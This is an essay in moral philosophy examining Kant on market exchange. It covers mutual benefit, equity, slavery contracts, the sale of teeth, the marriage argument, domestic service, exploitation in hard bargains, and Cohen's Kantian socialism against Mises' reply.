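Equity matters when circumstances change unexpectedly. In *Awards, incentives and mutual benefit* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden finds in Kant a broader account of how traders should regard each other even when nothing goes wrong. He is replying to the economist Bruno Frey, who worries that workers lose their sense of autonomy if they see their work merely as a market exchange. In 1784, while having a house built, Kant told his architect that he wanted to save money, but "in a way that the workers are also satisfied". The next day he gave the lecture in which he said that he and his mason serve each other. Sugden takes him to mean that each party should intend the benefit of both. Kant doesn't say what the builders should intend, but Sugden infers that they should reciprocate.

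Competition makes it harder to see what benefit traders could intend. If Franz had turned down a bricklaying job for Kant, Willy would have done it equally well for the same wage, and Franz would have earned as much elsewhere. Franz's decision to take the job therefore makes almost no difference to him or Kant. Sugden replies that Franz can see his bricklaying as his part in a project that as a whole gives Kant a house, and in an occupation that gives Franz a living. Sugden calls this *team reasoning*. It doesn't require Franz to be fond of Kant or to do more work than he is paid for.

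This is an attractive way to think about one's job, and it explains how a trader can look for a good price without regarding the other party as a mere tool. It has less support as an interpretation of Kant. An employer may want satisfied workers because they build sounder walls. Rauscher (2025), in *The Economy in the Feyerabend Lecture Notes on Natural Right*, observes that the student's notes report no systematic discussion of the economy, so the interpretation relies heavily on a few sentences about a mason and a servant.

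Sugden's account also leaves it unclear what the master owes once prices have risen. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit*, state a norm that people who enter an interaction voluntarily should conform to common expectations about how to behave in it. By that norm, the servant should get his rise if everyone expects masters to pay more in expensive years. Kant appeals instead to what this servant had in mind when he agreed, so his verdict does not depend on local custom.

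### Santori's derivation

Santori goes further and derives a duty from Kant's remark that he and the mason serve each other. He thinks the remark describes a way of valuing people that lies between using and respecting them, which he expresses in a *maxim of mutual assistance*: while I am carrying out a mutually beneficial contract, I will promote the other party's aims along with mine. The maxim does not apply before the contract, so traders may choose their partners freely and go into business for profit.

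To show that traders should adopt this maxim, Santori compares an indifferent trader with the prosperous man of Kant's fourth example. Kant says that a world of such people could exist but that nobody could rationally will it. We can, however, both conceive and will a market in which people assist each other. Santori concludes that traders have a duty to honour the spirit of their contracts as well as the terms.

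The weak point is the comparison between the customer and Kant's prosperous man. The prosperous man refuses to help anyone, and Kant thinks he cannot will that everybody do the same because he may need help himself one day. A customer who doesn't care whether the baker makes a profit may still give generously to the poor, and would call an ambulance if the baker collapsed. If everyone behaved like her, people in need would get help and everyone else would buy bread as they do now. Willing that doesn't seem irrational. We can also will a world of mutual assistance, but that doesn't make such assistance a duty, because passing Kant's test shows only that a maxim is permissible. We could will that all bakers learn their customers' names, for example, but they have no duty to do it.

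Santori also gives two accounts of what kind of duty this is. In the main text he says it is a duty of "honoring agreements", not of assistance, and that we owe it only to the person we are trading with. In a footnote he calls it a specification of the imperfect duty of beneficence. If the footnote is right, it is hard to see why the master should help his servant before someone worse off. The main text fits Kant's account of equity better, since Kant denies that the servant is asking for beneficence. But equity gives the servant a claim because of what he assumed when he made the contract. It does not require the master to promote the servant's aims in general.

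In a 2025 post for Cambridge University Press about a later book, Santori attributes the principle of mutual assistance to the eighteenth-century economist Antonio Genovesi, and the duty to honour the spirit of mutually beneficial contracts to Kant. That division seems right, because the servant passage supports the duty much better than it supports the principle.

### Indifferent strangers and the ideal market

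Suppose a traveller buys a loaf at a station from a baker she will never see again, and each thinks only about their own gain. Whether this sale violates Santori's maxim depends on what he means by promoting someone's aims. If handing over a good loaf and the right money is enough, both comply, and the maxim requires little more than honesty. If they must also care whether the other benefits, both fail. Santori asks traders to renounce "impersonality and egoism", which suggests the more demanding reading, under which a great many ordinary sales fall short.

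Santori can reply that people can fall short of an ideal without acting wrongly. He presents the market in the kingdom of ends as a model for judging real transactions, and says that their moral character diminishes as they depart from it. His main disagreement with Sugden is also about this use of an ideal, because he reads Sugden as describing how markets normally work. If behavioural scientists proved that everyone is an egoist, Santori argues, Sugden's defence of the market would collapse but Kant's ideal would survive, just as Kant thinks we ought to be sincere friends even if no sincere friend has ever existed.

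The contrast is less sharp than Santori makes it. Sugden writes that each party *should* intend mutual benefit, and Godden's review of Sugden's *The Community of Advantage* quotes him as saying that trade "is not, or should not be" a sphere in which people think only of what they can get and morality plays no part. Sugden, too, seems to be partly recommending an attitude. Proof that everyone is an egoist would still damage his view more than Santori's, because he also thinks that real traders often have this attitude.

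But what makes Santori's position secure also keeps it from fully answering the argument against exchange, which was about actual trades, such as those involving the bread and the walls. If all traders were egoists, a critic could accept that a moral market is conceivable but object that no one has ever traded in one. To defend the sale at the station, we need a reason that applies to the traveller and the baker as they are.

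### From the servant to the mason

When Santori explains what counts as an aim, he says that inflation has kept the mason from getting what he hoped for, and that Kant thought it would be moral to raise the mason's pay. But Kant said this about the servant. In the lecture notes, he doesn't mention rising prices when he discusses the mason.

The slip matters because a mason who quotes a price for a garden wall often accepts the risk that his costs will change. A mason who spends a year on a house for a fixed sum paid at the end is in much the same position as the servant, since the money may lose its value before he receives it. But suppose a mason has agreed to build a wall for 3,000 and would have accepted as little as 2,400. If the price of bricks rises on Monday and adds 700 to his costs, the least he would now accept is 3,100, so he would do better not to build. The owner might kindly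 offer him another 100, but the mason has no claim in equity to it if he quoted a fixed price so that the owner would not have to worry about the cost of bricks. He would have kept the savings if bricks had become cheaper.

According to Kant, the servant agreed to 20 thalers on the assumption that prices would stay low, so he did not knowingly take the risk that they would rise. Santori replaces the servant with a mason, which makes a claim that depends on this assumption look like a feature of market exchange in general. But when someone buys a loaf and eats it the same morning, the parties have no time to discover that they were relying on any assumption.

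### Consent and beneficence as separate duties

On a simpler view, consent settles whether a trader may use the other party, and beneficence is a further duty that traders have as human beings. The traveller may use the baker to get bread because he is willing to sell it to her. She must also make other people's happiness one of her ends, but she need not begin with the baker. If she never helps him, she may fail to treat him as an end, but as Walla notes, this does not amount to using him merely as a means.

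This view explains why the sale at the station is innocent and takes account of Kant's remark about indifference. Someone who trades honestly all her life but never helps anybody has failed in a duty, but that does not make each of her purchases wrong. The duty also extends to people who have nothing to trade. A hungry man who cannot afford a loaf may have a better claim on the baker's generosity than a regular customer who would like a discount.

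Kant leaves us latitude in deciding whom to help and how much, but as Madden points out, some choices may still be better than others. Trading with someone often puts us in a good position to help him. An owner who sees his mason carrying bricks by hand can easily lend him a wheelbarrow, while a stranger across town would not know that he needed one. The owner has a reason to help the mason in particular, even if the contract gives the mason no special claim to the owner's beneficence.

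The simpler view explains the servant's case less well. He did consent to 20 thalers, and Kant says that he is not asking for beneficence. If he had consented to that wage only while prices stayed low, the master would be breaking the contract by paying no more, and Kant denies that. It seems better to add equity as a third and much narrower duty, the duty not to hold someone to the letter of an agreement when circumstances he reasonably took for granted have changed and he did not accept the risk of that change. The master can fail in this duty even if he respects the servant's freedom to leave and gives generously to the poor.

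## Agreements that consent cannot make permissible

If the poor mother agrees to become the rich man's slave in return for her children's schooling, he has her consent to exactly what he intends to do. But Kant thinks she cannot make herself his slave. The formula of humanity covers humanity in one's own person, so people can do wrong by agreeing to something. In his legal philosophy, Kant includes among the duties of Right a duty not to make oneself a mere means for others, which he bases on what he calls the right of humanity in our own person (6:236).

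Failing in a duty to oneself does not always cancel a contract. A gifted violinist who sells her violin to live in idleness neglects her duty to develop her talents, but the buyer still owns the violin. To show that an agreement has no force, Kant has to establish that one party lacked the power to give what he promised. He tries to do this for agreements involving slavery, body parts and sex, with uneven success.

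### Selling oneself into slavery

At 6:283 Kant says that a contract is self-contradictory and void if one party gives up his whole freedom for the other's advantage. Someone who gives up his whole freedom ceases to be a person, and only a person can have a duty to keep a contract, so he would have no duty to keep this one. Kant returns to the point at 6:330, where he says that nobody can bind himself to such dependence, because he can make a contract only as a person.

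Good terms make no difference to this argument. The schools may be excellent and the master kind, and the mother may have bargained hard for both. But it is not obvious that she would cease to be a person. She would still think, make plans and know right from wrong, and Kant would hardly deny it. She would lose her legal standing, and the argument is better if it is about that loss. A court enforcing the contract would have to treat her both as owing obedience under an agreement and as unable to have rights or duties under any agreement.

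Even so, the contradiction only affects a promise to obey in future. If the mother could hand herself over on the spot, as the seller of a horse hands over the horse, she would have no duty left to perform. Kant can reply that she does not own herself, so she has nothing to hand over. His argument seems to depend more on that premise than on the contradiction.

Few people sign contracts into slavery, but many agree to work for a master, and Kant argues that this can also make them slaves. Someone who agrees to do any permissible kind of work, in whatever amount the master demands, in return for wages, board or protection, only appears to be a servant. A master entitled to use a man's strength as he pleases could exhaust it until the man despaired or died, as Kant says had happened to Black workers on the Sugar Islands of the Caribbean. So a person may hire himself out only for work that is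 definite in kind and amount. A mason may agree to build a wall of a certain length for 3,000, but not to build whatever the owner likes for as long as the owner likes, even at a higher wage.

Kant makes an exception for criminals. He thinks a court may make a convict the property of another person, who may sell him and use his powers, though not for shameful purposes or at the cost of his life or limbs. This is awkward for Kant, because it means the law can treat a human being as property, and only doing so by contract is incoherent. Kant also says at 6:331 that a convict's inborn personality protects him from being treated merely as a means, but it is hard to see what remains of that protection when his owner can sell him.

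### Kant on the enslavement of Africans

The argument about contracts does not apply to the Atlantic slave trade, since its victims had not sold themselves. Kant had other grounds for condemning it. He held that every human being is born free, because nobody has committed a crime at birth, and that even a slave's child owes nothing for the cost of his upbringing. But while he was writing the *Groundwork*, he defended race-based slavery. Kleingeld explains that this defence rested on the allegation that Africans and indigenous Americans were deficient in the capacity for thought and action. Since Kant located humanity in such capacities, his error was more a false claim about whom the formula of humanity fully protects than a failure to consider the formula.

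Kleingeld argued in papers of 2007 and 2014 that Kant had dropped this hierarchy by the time of his later writings, and those writings give her view considerable support. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he attacks European conquest overseas and describes the Sugar Islands as a seat of the cruellest slavery (8:359). In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:353) he says that Europeans need a contract to settle on land that southern African herders or American hunting peoples depend on, and that they must not exploit those peoples' ignorance in making it. He could not have required a contract with people he thought incapable of making one.

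Other evidence is less encouraging. When Kant explains in the same book how various goods became money, he lists slaves on the Guinea Coast alongside cowrie shells and iron bars, without criticism. He also never published a call for abolition, although the movement was gaining ground in parts of Europe. Pascoe (2022), in *Kant's Theory of Labour*, suggests that Kant's theory of labour may have led him to reject slavery in the Doctrine of Right as much as any change in his thinking about race did. Her suggestion is compatible with Kleingeld's, because a theory of labour can explain why no person may become a slave by contract, but it protects Africans only if one accepts that they are persons in the full sense.

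### Teeth and other parts of the body

Dentists in Kant's time bought healthy teeth from poor people and implanted them in rich people's mouths. Kant objects to this in *Duties towards the Body in Respect of Sexual Impulse* (1963), an English version of notes from ethics courses he gave between 1775 and 1780. He argues that an owner must be a person and what he owns must be a thing. Nobody can be both, so nobody owns himself. Since the body is part of the self, a man "is not entitled to sell a limb, not even one of his teeth".

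This argument is incomplete. Kant allows a surgeon to remove a diseased limb and a barber to cut hair, so he accepts that people may decide what happens to parts of their bodies for some purposes. We cannot determine which purposes are acceptable from the premise that people do not own themselves.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:423), Kant gives a different reason. He says that giving away or selling a tooth for transplant is partly murdering oneself, as is having oneself castrated to make an easier living as a singer. Since he condemns giving a tooth away as well as selling it, payment cannot be what makes the transaction wrong. He objects to damaging the body for some optional end. The passage belongs to the doctrine of virtue, so it concerns a duty to oneself that the state does not enforce, and Kant does not say there that the dentist's contract is void.

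Kant's objection to selling a tooth is still puzzling. A mason who ruins his knees over thirty years of laying bricks loses far more, yet Kant never says he should stop. A defender can say that the mason earns his money by building and the damage is a side effect, whereas the seller earns his by giving up the tooth itself. This explains why Kant might say that only the seller uses his own body as a mere means, but not why the smaller loss is the graver wrong. It also gives little reason to condemn someone who gives a kidney to her brother and remains as able to pursue her ends as before.

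Kant rejects one bargain over the body on grounds of justice rather than a duty to oneself. Suppose doctors offer to spare a condemned prisoner if he agrees to dangerous experiments and survives them. The prisoner might be eager to accept, and the doctors might learn something useful, but Kant says that a court would reject the proposal with contempt, because justice ceases to be justice if anyone can buy it (6:332). The prisoner's consent cannot make the agreement permissible because he has no right to trade away his punishment.

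### The marriage argument

Kant's treatment of sex looks at first like an extension of what he says about teeth, but it needs further premises. It also contains his fullest account of how two people can use each other and remain persons. Drawing on the lectures and on 6:277–280, we can set it out in steps:

1. Someone who desires another person sexually wants to enjoy that person's body, and does not want the person's work or skill.
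2. Anyone who gives himself up to such enjoyment turns himself into a thing, and so violates the right of humanity in his own person.
3. A person is an indivisible whole, so whoever acquires the sexual use of a part of the body acquires the whole person.
4. If two people acquire each other completely and on equal terms, each gets himself back by possessing the one who possesses him.
5. Only a lifelong and exclusive marriage brings this about.
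6. So sex is permissible only in marriage.

The argument rules out several arrangements that people freely agree to. A prostitute lets out her person for money. In concubinage, Kant's term for a sexual relationship without marriage, both partners may want the same pleasure and neither need pay the other, but each has a claim to only part of the other. A man with two wives receives the whole of each but gives each only half of himself. Kant also condemns "left-hand" marriages, in which a nobleman married a woman of lower rank but withheld his rank and property from her.

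Kant concludes at 6:279 that nobody can legally hold a person to a promise of sex on a particular occasion, and that either partner in concubinage may end the arrangement at any time without wronging the other. This is the most attractive part of his account, and one can accept it without the rest, because it requires only that a person be free to refuse at the time, whatever she said the day before. Few people would want a court to enforce a promise of sex, or to award damages for breaking one, even if they see nothing wrong with sex outside marriage.

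### Why hiring the mason does not acquire him

The indivisibility of the person cannot distinguish sex from bricklaying. If a person is an indivisible whole, it seems that an owner who hires a mason's arms must also acquire the mason, since arms are as much a part of a man as any other organ. Yet Kant says in the lectures that one may use another's hands, feet and "even all his powers" with his consent.

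The form of the agreement cannot distinguish prostitution from wage labour. Pascoe explains that, on Kant's view, a worker rents out his labour, skill or faculties and keeps the right to his person. Someone who hires a mason gets a claim to have a wall built, and the mason moves his own arms to build it. But a prostitute can also agree to do particular things for a fixed time and price, perhaps in more definite terms than the mason, and she moves her own body in doing them.

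That leaves step 1, the claim about desire. According to the lectures, sexual desire is directed at people themselves and not at "their work and services", and once a man has satisfied it he throws the other person away like a squeezed lemon. Sabourin (2025), in *Kant on Marriage*, tests this against other uses of the body. A customer who hires a carpenter wants furniture, and ballet dancers who lift one another want to perform a dance. A painter's model is a harder case, since people enjoy looking at her body, but Sabourin thinks the model is still not the object of an appetite. Sabourin takes Kant's answer to be that sexual desire, unlike the wish to dance or paint, turns people into objects by its nature, though she thinks this may be too simple.

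Kant gives a reason to doubt this when he admits in the lectures that sexual love can combine with what he calls human love, which includes good will and pleasure in the other's happiness, and can take on its character. An unmarried couple might love each other in that way. They would want more than each other's bodies, and neither would abandon the other afterwards. Without the claim that desire itself excludes such concern, Kant has not shown that the couple acquire each other any more than the owner acquires the mason.

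### Whether possessing each other repairs the wrong

If Kant is right that sex makes each partner a thing, mutual possession seems to produce two things instead of one. Reciprocity did not make it permissible for the owner and the mason to blackmail each other, and it would not make it permissible for two people to sign contracts to be each other's slaves. Each would own his owner, so by the reasoning of step 4 each would get himself back. But Kant must say that both contracts are void, so possessing one's possessor does not in general make one a person again.

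Kant replies in the appendix he later added to the Doctrine of Right. He says at 6:359 that a spouse has something like the right to use and enjoy a thing that belongs to someone else, without owning the other spouse, and exercises this right without infringing the other's personality. Sabourin points out that the comparison is imperfect, because in Roman law such a right presupposes that somebody owns the thing, and Kant denies that people own even themselves. A deeper difficulty is that if spouses can use each other sexually without infringing each other's personality, as this reply requires, then sex need not turn anyone into a thing.

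Commentators have tried to make better sense of the idea of restoration. Sabourin sorts their proposals into two groups. Some commentators, including Matthew Altman and Lara Denis, accept Kant's claim that spouses form a single unit, so neither ever loses possession of himself. Altman adds that the law can compel spouses to respect each other, at least outwardly. Sabourin objects that even if this protects them from each other, it does not address how each supposedly makes himself an object.

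Barbara Herman's influential 1993 article considers that reading but prefers another, on which marriage changes sexual desire instead of compensating for it. She suggests that legal institutions can shape how people regard each other morally. A husband who must share his home and fortunes with his wife, and answer for her welfare, may come to desire her as a person and not just as a body. Herman also connects Kant with the radical feminist Andrea Dworkin, who argued that intercourse makes women into objects and that women take part in this themselves. For both writers, consent cannot remove the problem, because a person who consents is agreeing to be made an object. One large difference is that Kant thinks this happens equally to both partners, whereas Dworkin was writing about what men do to women.

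Herman's proposal is more believable than the claim that spouses get themselves back by acquiring each other. But as Sabourin observes, Kant regarded sexual desire as a natural impulse, so he probably did not expect a legal institution to transform it. The proposal also makes the result depend on what happens between the spouses. Some husbands remain as callous as they were before marriage, and some unmarried people treat each other with great consideration. Elizabeth Brake concludes that Kant was wrong to seek the remedy in a legal status, because making an object of someone is a failure of virtue and the cure is respect for one's partner. That seems right, and it removes the reason for thinking that agreement between unmarried people can never be enough.

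Marriage in Kant's time did not meet his standard either. He requires equal possession, yet he classes all women as passive citizens, who may not vote. He also finds no conflict between equality and a law that makes the husband his wife's master, so long as the husband's authority rests on his natural superiority in serving the household's interests (6:279). Sabourin argues that Kant's objection to left-hand marriages applies here too: if a nobleman who withholds his rank from his wife does not truly marry her, the same should hold for any husband whose civil status his wife cannot share. She concludes that Kant ought to have given women equal civil status.

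Sex within marriage still requires consent. Sabourin holds that forcing sex on anyone violates the innate right to freedom. Kant asks whether a husband may have sex with a wife who feels no desire for it (6:426) but leaves the question open. Thomas Mertens takes his silence as approval, but Brake holds that approval would contradict the freedom marriage is supposed to protect. Brake's answer fits Kant better, because a marriage in which one spouse could not refuse sex would come close to the contract he declared void at 6:283.

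### Using someone as a thing

Some recent interpreters think these difficulties arise from treating sex as one more case of using a person merely as a means. On their reading, Kant recognises a different wrong, using a person *as a thing*. The mason's consent changes how the owner uses him, because the mason puts his own skill to work for a purpose he has accepted. But someone who consents to be used as a thing is still used as a thing. He needs a partner who shares his ends. Traders keep their separate ends and arrange to serve both, but lovers should each find out what the other wants and be ready to change their own wants in response. These interpreters think people can do this without marrying.

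This is more helpful advice about sex than Kant's own, and it explains why a person may have a complaint about an encounter she agreed to. It is less secure as a reading of Kant. At 6:359 he describes a spouse as making direct use of a person "as of a thing" and also as a means to an end, while leaving that person's personality intact. So he applies both expressions to the same use, and he does not treat using someone as a thing as always wrong. The distinction also needs an independent account of what it is to use someone as a thing, because defining it only as the kind of use that consent does not put right would leave the problem unexplained.

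According to *Mere and Partial Means* (2002), to treat someone merely as a means is to treat her *wholly* as an object. Feminist writers have followed Kant in concentrating on this extreme, but there are degrees between it and respecting a person's autonomy, and some of them are morally suspect too. A sculptor might pay his model what he promised and let her leave whenever she wished, yet discuss her body with his visitors as if she could not hear. Her consent to pose is valid, and he does not treat her merely as a means in this sense, but she still has reason to resent him.

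### Servants as members of the household

Kant places marriage in a category of rights he invented, which he calls rights to persons akin to rights to things. These rights cover a household's spouses, children and servants. The head of the house *possesses* these people as one possesses a thing but may *use* them only as persons. In practice, possession means that he can bring them back if they leave. If a cook runs away, Kant allows her master to fetch her home on his own authority and to demand her from anyone who has taken her in. If a hired mason fails to appear, however, his employer has a claim against him but may not force him to come.

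At 6:360–361, Kant distinguishes a craftsman or day labourer, who hires himself out for a particular job, from a domestic servant, who agrees to do whatever is permissible for the good of the household and so gives her person into the master's possession. The servant's agreement is hard to reconcile with 6:330, where Kant says that people may contract only for work that is definite in kind and amount. Pascoe traces the category of domestic servant to early notes in which Kant worked out his views on sex and slavery together, which may help explain why the servant's position looks so much like a milder form of the slave's. Kant knew such households first as a young tutor in other people's homes and later as the employer of a manservant.

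Kant limits what a servant's contract can permit. It may not last for life, and either side may give notice. The master may use his servants but not use them up, and the servants may also judge where use becomes abuse. In theory, these limits separate service from slavery. But Kant also lets the master fetch a runaway back before anyone has looked into why she ran. A maid who fled because her master beat her would have to return to his house while a court considered her complaint, so her right to judge what counts as abuse would do little to protect her when she needed it.

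The rule also fits badly with the idea that a servant "must also will it". If permissible use depends on actual consent to this work for this master, as Kleingeld holds, a cook who runs away has clearly withdrawn her consent. Her master may have a claim to compensation because she left without notice, but he has no more justification for bringing her back by force than the owner has for forcing the mason to work.

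## Hard bargains and wage labour

Suppose the owner of the garden learns that the mason's rent is due on Friday and that nobody else has work for him this week. Ordinarily the mason would hold out for about 3,000, but this week he can't wait, so he accepts the owner's offer of 2,450. The lowest price the mason would accept is still 2,400 and the highest the owner would pay is still 3,600, so the mason gains 50 and the owner 1,150. The owner has told no lies and made no threats, and he would have accepted a refusal. The sale therefore passes the tests of consent and of shared terms, but many people would still say the owner took advantage of the mason.

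### Exploitation without lies or threats

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of him. It differs from deception because the exploited person may know exactly what he is agreeing to, and from coercion because it doesn't require a threat. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coercing someone involves threatening to make him worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. The owner would deceive the mason by inventing a rival builder who charges 2,400, and would coerce him by threatening to damage his tools. He does neither, because the mason is already under enough pressure to accept.

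In a case Nancy Davis described in 1984, a poor mother agrees to become a rich man's slave. He doesn't threaten her, since her children will be no worse off if she refuses. But the case is a poor test of whether her need matters, because Kant thinks a contract to become a slave is void whoever signs it, rich or poor. Suppose the rich man instead asks her to keep house for him, with her evenings free and a month's notice on either side, in return for schooling for her children worth half of what other housekeepers earn. She is no longer selling herself, so if he wrongs her, her need must be part of the reason.

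It is hard to say when an advantage is unfair. Comparing what each party gains makes some very needy people look well treated. Suppose the mason is so desperate that he would build the wall for 1,500. At 2,450 he gains 950 and the owner still gains 1,150, so the bargain looks much more equal than before, although the mason receives the same money and needs it more. If the two split the gains equally, he would get 2,550, whereas a mason who would accept no less than 2,400 would get 3,000, so the poorer man would get less because he was poorer.

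A better comparison is with what the mason would get if he were in no hurry. By that standard, his need costs him 550. But a low price isn't always exploitative. A mason might build a wall for 2,450 in a slow season because he prefers working to sitting at home, and his customer would do nothing wrong by accepting. We need to explain how that customer differs from the owner who gets the same price because the mason's rent is due.

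### Whether need invalidates consent

One answer is that the needy mason does not really consent. Onora O'Neill, who has also written about famine, explains consent in terms of the possibility of refusal. Course notes from Simon Fraser University (2006) that follow her account count taking advantage of a person's unfortunate situation as a form of coercion. They draw no sharp boundary between coercion and negotiation, but treat "selling food at colossal prices" to desperate people as a clear case. On this view the seller coerces the buyer because a starving person cannot turn down food, even though the seller did not cause the famine and a buyer who refused would be no worse off than if the seller had stayed at home.

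The mason isn't starving, but if he refuses the job he may lose his home. If that means he cannot genuinely consent, then on Kleingeld's account, too, the owner seems to use him merely as a means. But he would be no more able to refuse 3,000, or even 3,500, so an owner who paid him generously would also be using him merely as a means. The safest way for an owner to avoid this would be to hire only masons with savings, which would be disastrous for those without any. Similarly, a starving man cannot refuse bread at the ordinary price, yet the baker who sells it to him does not coerce him. The famine example is convincing because the price is colossal, and the buyer's inability to refuse doesn't explain why the price matters.

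A defender of O'Neill could say that the mason genuinely consents to build the wall but not to take 550 off his price. This gives the right result in both cases and suggests a remedy. But it assumes that his need should not bring the price below 3,000, and we cannot learn that by asking whether he consented.

O'Neill has a better argument from the other half of the formula. The course notes quote the principle that treating people as ends requires us to "sustain and extend one another's capacities for autonomous action", and add that famine, great poverty and powerlessness undercut such action. At 3,000, the mason could pay his rent and have something left to live on while he looked for his next job. At 2,450, he will probably have to take the first offer he gets next month as well. That is a good reason for the owner to pay more. If he doesn't, he fails to treat the mason as an end, but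 that alone doesn't mean he uses him merely as a means.

### Taking advantage of weakness

Allen Wood bases his account of exploitation on respect rather than consent. He argues that we fail to respect people when we treat their vulnerability as an opportunity to advance our own interests, and that this can degrade them even if they agree to the arrangement and benefit from it.

Wood's account separates the slow season from the week when the rent is due. In the slow season, the customer gets a cheap wall because the mason would rather be busy. When the rent is due, the owner has found out about the mason's trouble and bases his offer on it. The mason may well find this humiliating, especially if the owner mentions the rent while haggling. The account also explains why an owner who knows about the rent and pays 3,000 does nothing wrong, because he benefits from the mason's work but not from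 the mason's fear of eviction.

But plenty of people honestly make a living from other people's weaknesses. Surgeons depend on illness, and a locksmith earns most of his money from people who are locked out. Wood can reply that these people profit by relieving the weakness, but the owner of the garden also relieves the mason's, since the mason could not pay his rent without the 2,450. The natural way to distinguish the cases is by price. An honest locksmith called out at midnight charges his usual fee, or a bit more for getting out of bed, whereas an exploitative one charges ten times as much. Wood's account then needs some idea of a fair price, as O'Neill's did.

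The owner has no duty to build a wall. If he had kept his money, the mason would have lost 50 and perhaps his lodgings, and nobody would have accused the owner of exploiting him. It also seems strange that the owner could do wrong by making the mason better off when it would not have been wrong to do nothing for him.

A good Kantian reply is that the formula of humanity does not rank actions by how much good they do, and that a person who may refuse to deal with someone may not therefore deal with him in any way he likes. I need not invite my neighbour to dinner, but if I do, I may not mock him in front of the other guests, even if he would rather come and be mocked than stay at home. This reply shows only that a beneficial bargain *can* be wrong. To show that the owner's bargain is wrong, we also need to find something in his conduct that resembles mockery. His deliberate use of the mason's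 fear does, but it would be harder to find a resemblance in the conduct of an owner who knew nothing about the rent and simply made a low offer.

Whether this disrespect amounts to using the mason merely as a means depends on the definition. Pallikkathayil includes any act that expresses a denial of someone's equal standing, so she could count it. For Kleingeld, the owner does not use the mason merely as a means if the mason's consent was genuine and the owner would, on principle, have respected a refusal. Kleingeld's narrower definition seems preferable here, because it lets us say that the owner took the mason's answer seriously and still treated him badly.

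Sticker (2025) takes Kant's instruction not to make ourselves mere means for others (6:236) to imply that we should not accept domination or exploitation. If so, a person's agreement to be exploited does not show that the arrangement is acceptable. But it would be harsh to tell the mason that he has a duty to turn down 2,450 and lose his home. Sticker makes better use of the idea when he cites it in support of a universal basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. If this payment covered the mason's rent, he could refuse a bad offer without risking his home.

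### People whom nobody needs

On a third view, the owner fails in beneficence or justice but does not use the mason merely as a means. If the owner pays 3,000 when he could have had the wall built for 2,450, he in effect gives the mason 550. Since beneficence leaves him some choice about whom to help, an owner who pays 2,450 and sends the other 550 to a hospital may have done all it requires.

This is easier to accept because people in the mason's position are often not the worst off. Sweatshop workers have long hours, poor pay and dangerous conditions, but they commonly earn more than they could by scavenging or doing other local work, and many people go to great lengths to get these jobs. A factory owner who wants a steady supply of workers also has a selfish reason to keep the jobs more attractive than the alternatives. Nobody has such a reason to look after a person who is too ill to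 work or who lives where there is no factory. Some Kantians argue that ignoring such a person treats him as a mere *thing*, and that Kant's ethics should prohibit this separately from treating him as a mere means. They can then explain what is wrong with a rich neighbour who never hires anyone and would not care if the mason slept in a ditch.

*Poverty, Dignity, and the Kingdom of Ends* makes a related point from Kant's remark that members of the kingdom of ends stand to one another "as ends and means". It argues that poverty should not be understood mainly as exploitation or a failure to help. On its account, being used merely as a means is one kind of disrespect, but a deeper kind is the "denial of decent opportunities to act as means for others". The mason wants people to use his skill, and he is in trouble because only one person wants to use it this week. This is the reverse of the usual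 worry that commerce uses people. With three customers bidding for his time, he would get his 3,000 even if all three bargained as hard as the owner.

The appeal to beneficence leaves out the mason's complaint that the owner took advantage of *him*, which a gift to a hospital does not answer. The complaint does not easily fit into Kant's theory of Right either, because it does not concern a broken agreement or a violated property right. Wood's account describes the complaint best. The owner who exploits the rent fails to respect the mason, and would do so even if he were generous to everybody else.

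### Hermann Cohen's case against wage labour

The mason has one bad week, but many wage workers can never go long without work. Kantian socialists have argued that wage labour as a whole uses them merely as means. The most important of these socialists was Hermann Cohen (1842–1918), founder of the Marburg school of neo-Kantian philosophy. Cohen called Kant "the true and real originator of German socialism" (van der Linden 1994, *Cohen's Socialist Reconstruction of Kant's Ethics*).

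Cohen's complaint that employers treat workers as commodities relies on Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Widmer's *Hermann Cohen's Neo-Kantian Ethical Socialism* quotes an 1889 book in which Cohen wrote that as long as others regard us "merely as labour values", we function as means and they use us up as such. Employers in a labour market seem to regard people this way. An employer who needs forty hours of bricklaying compares the cost of one mason with that of another, and perhaps with that of a machine.

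Kant would not have accepted the argument in this form, since he gives skill and diligence in work a market price (4:435) without putting a price on the worker. Cohen's word "merely" makes his claim more defensible, because he objects to regarding workers as *nothing but* labour values. But then his objection applies to employers who regard workers that way, and it doesn't follow that everyone who pays wages does.

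A second argument does not depend on prices. In Kant's kingdom of ends, the members make the laws that they obey. Cohen held that all our institutions should follow this model, and *Kantian Ethics and Socialism*, van der Linden's study of the tradition, concludes that capitalist enterprises must become cooperatives. In an ordinary building firm, the owner decides which jobs to take, but in a cooperative the masons vote on the jobs, the hours and how to divide the income.

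This objection to wage labour is more promising, because good pay and kind treatment do not answer it. But the kingdom of ends is a community under *moral* laws, and it is not obvious that its members must also vote on practical matters such as when bricks are delivered. Violinists accept a conductor's decisions without being used merely as means. Even in a cooperative, a mason who loses a vote must do work he argued against. A cooperative also gives its members a say over one another but no power over the people who buy their work, so if they need money by Friday and have only one customer, they too may have to build his wall for 2,450.

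Scholars disagree about what Cohen was trying to prove. Many read him as proposing to reorganise work so that it respects our humanity. Widmer thinks he used labour mainly as an example, and that his main aim was to offer an alternative to historical materialism, the Marxist account of history, so that people could see social practices in an ethical light. If she is right, we should not expect him to show that each employer wrongs each employee.

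*Can Kant's Formula of the End in Itself Condemn Capitalism?* (2019) asks whether any existing argument shows that the ban on using people merely as means creates a strict duty that condemns capitalism. Such a duty would allow no exceptions. If it prohibited wage labour as such, a widow who pays a gardener well for two mornings a week and treats him kindly would violate it as surely as a sweatshop owner, which is very hard to believe.

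### Mises and the worker's consent

The economist Ludwig von Mises attacked Cohen in a chapter that Econlib has published online as *The Categorical Imperative as a Foundation for Socialism*. He complained that the neo-Kantians passed judgement on society without learning economics. According to the Mises Institute, he thought Cohen's conclusion needed an extra premise, such as Marx's theory that employers pay workers less than the value of what they produce, and that economists had refuted such theories.

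Mises also replied in Kant's own terms. He wrote that each of us sees other people "first of all, only" as means to his purposes, but is also a means to theirs. He concluded that everyone is both means and end, and lives better as a result. He compared society to an organism, whose parts Kant had described as all being ends and means for one another.

The Mises Institute essay suggests that Cohen would probably disagree, and he would have good reason to. In the examples of the two blackmailers and the goose, reciprocity did not prevent treatment merely as a means. The comparison with an organism weakens the argument further, since the heart and lungs serve each other but neither has any purposes that the other could respect. A person and those around him can also be useful to each other without anyone asking what he wants.

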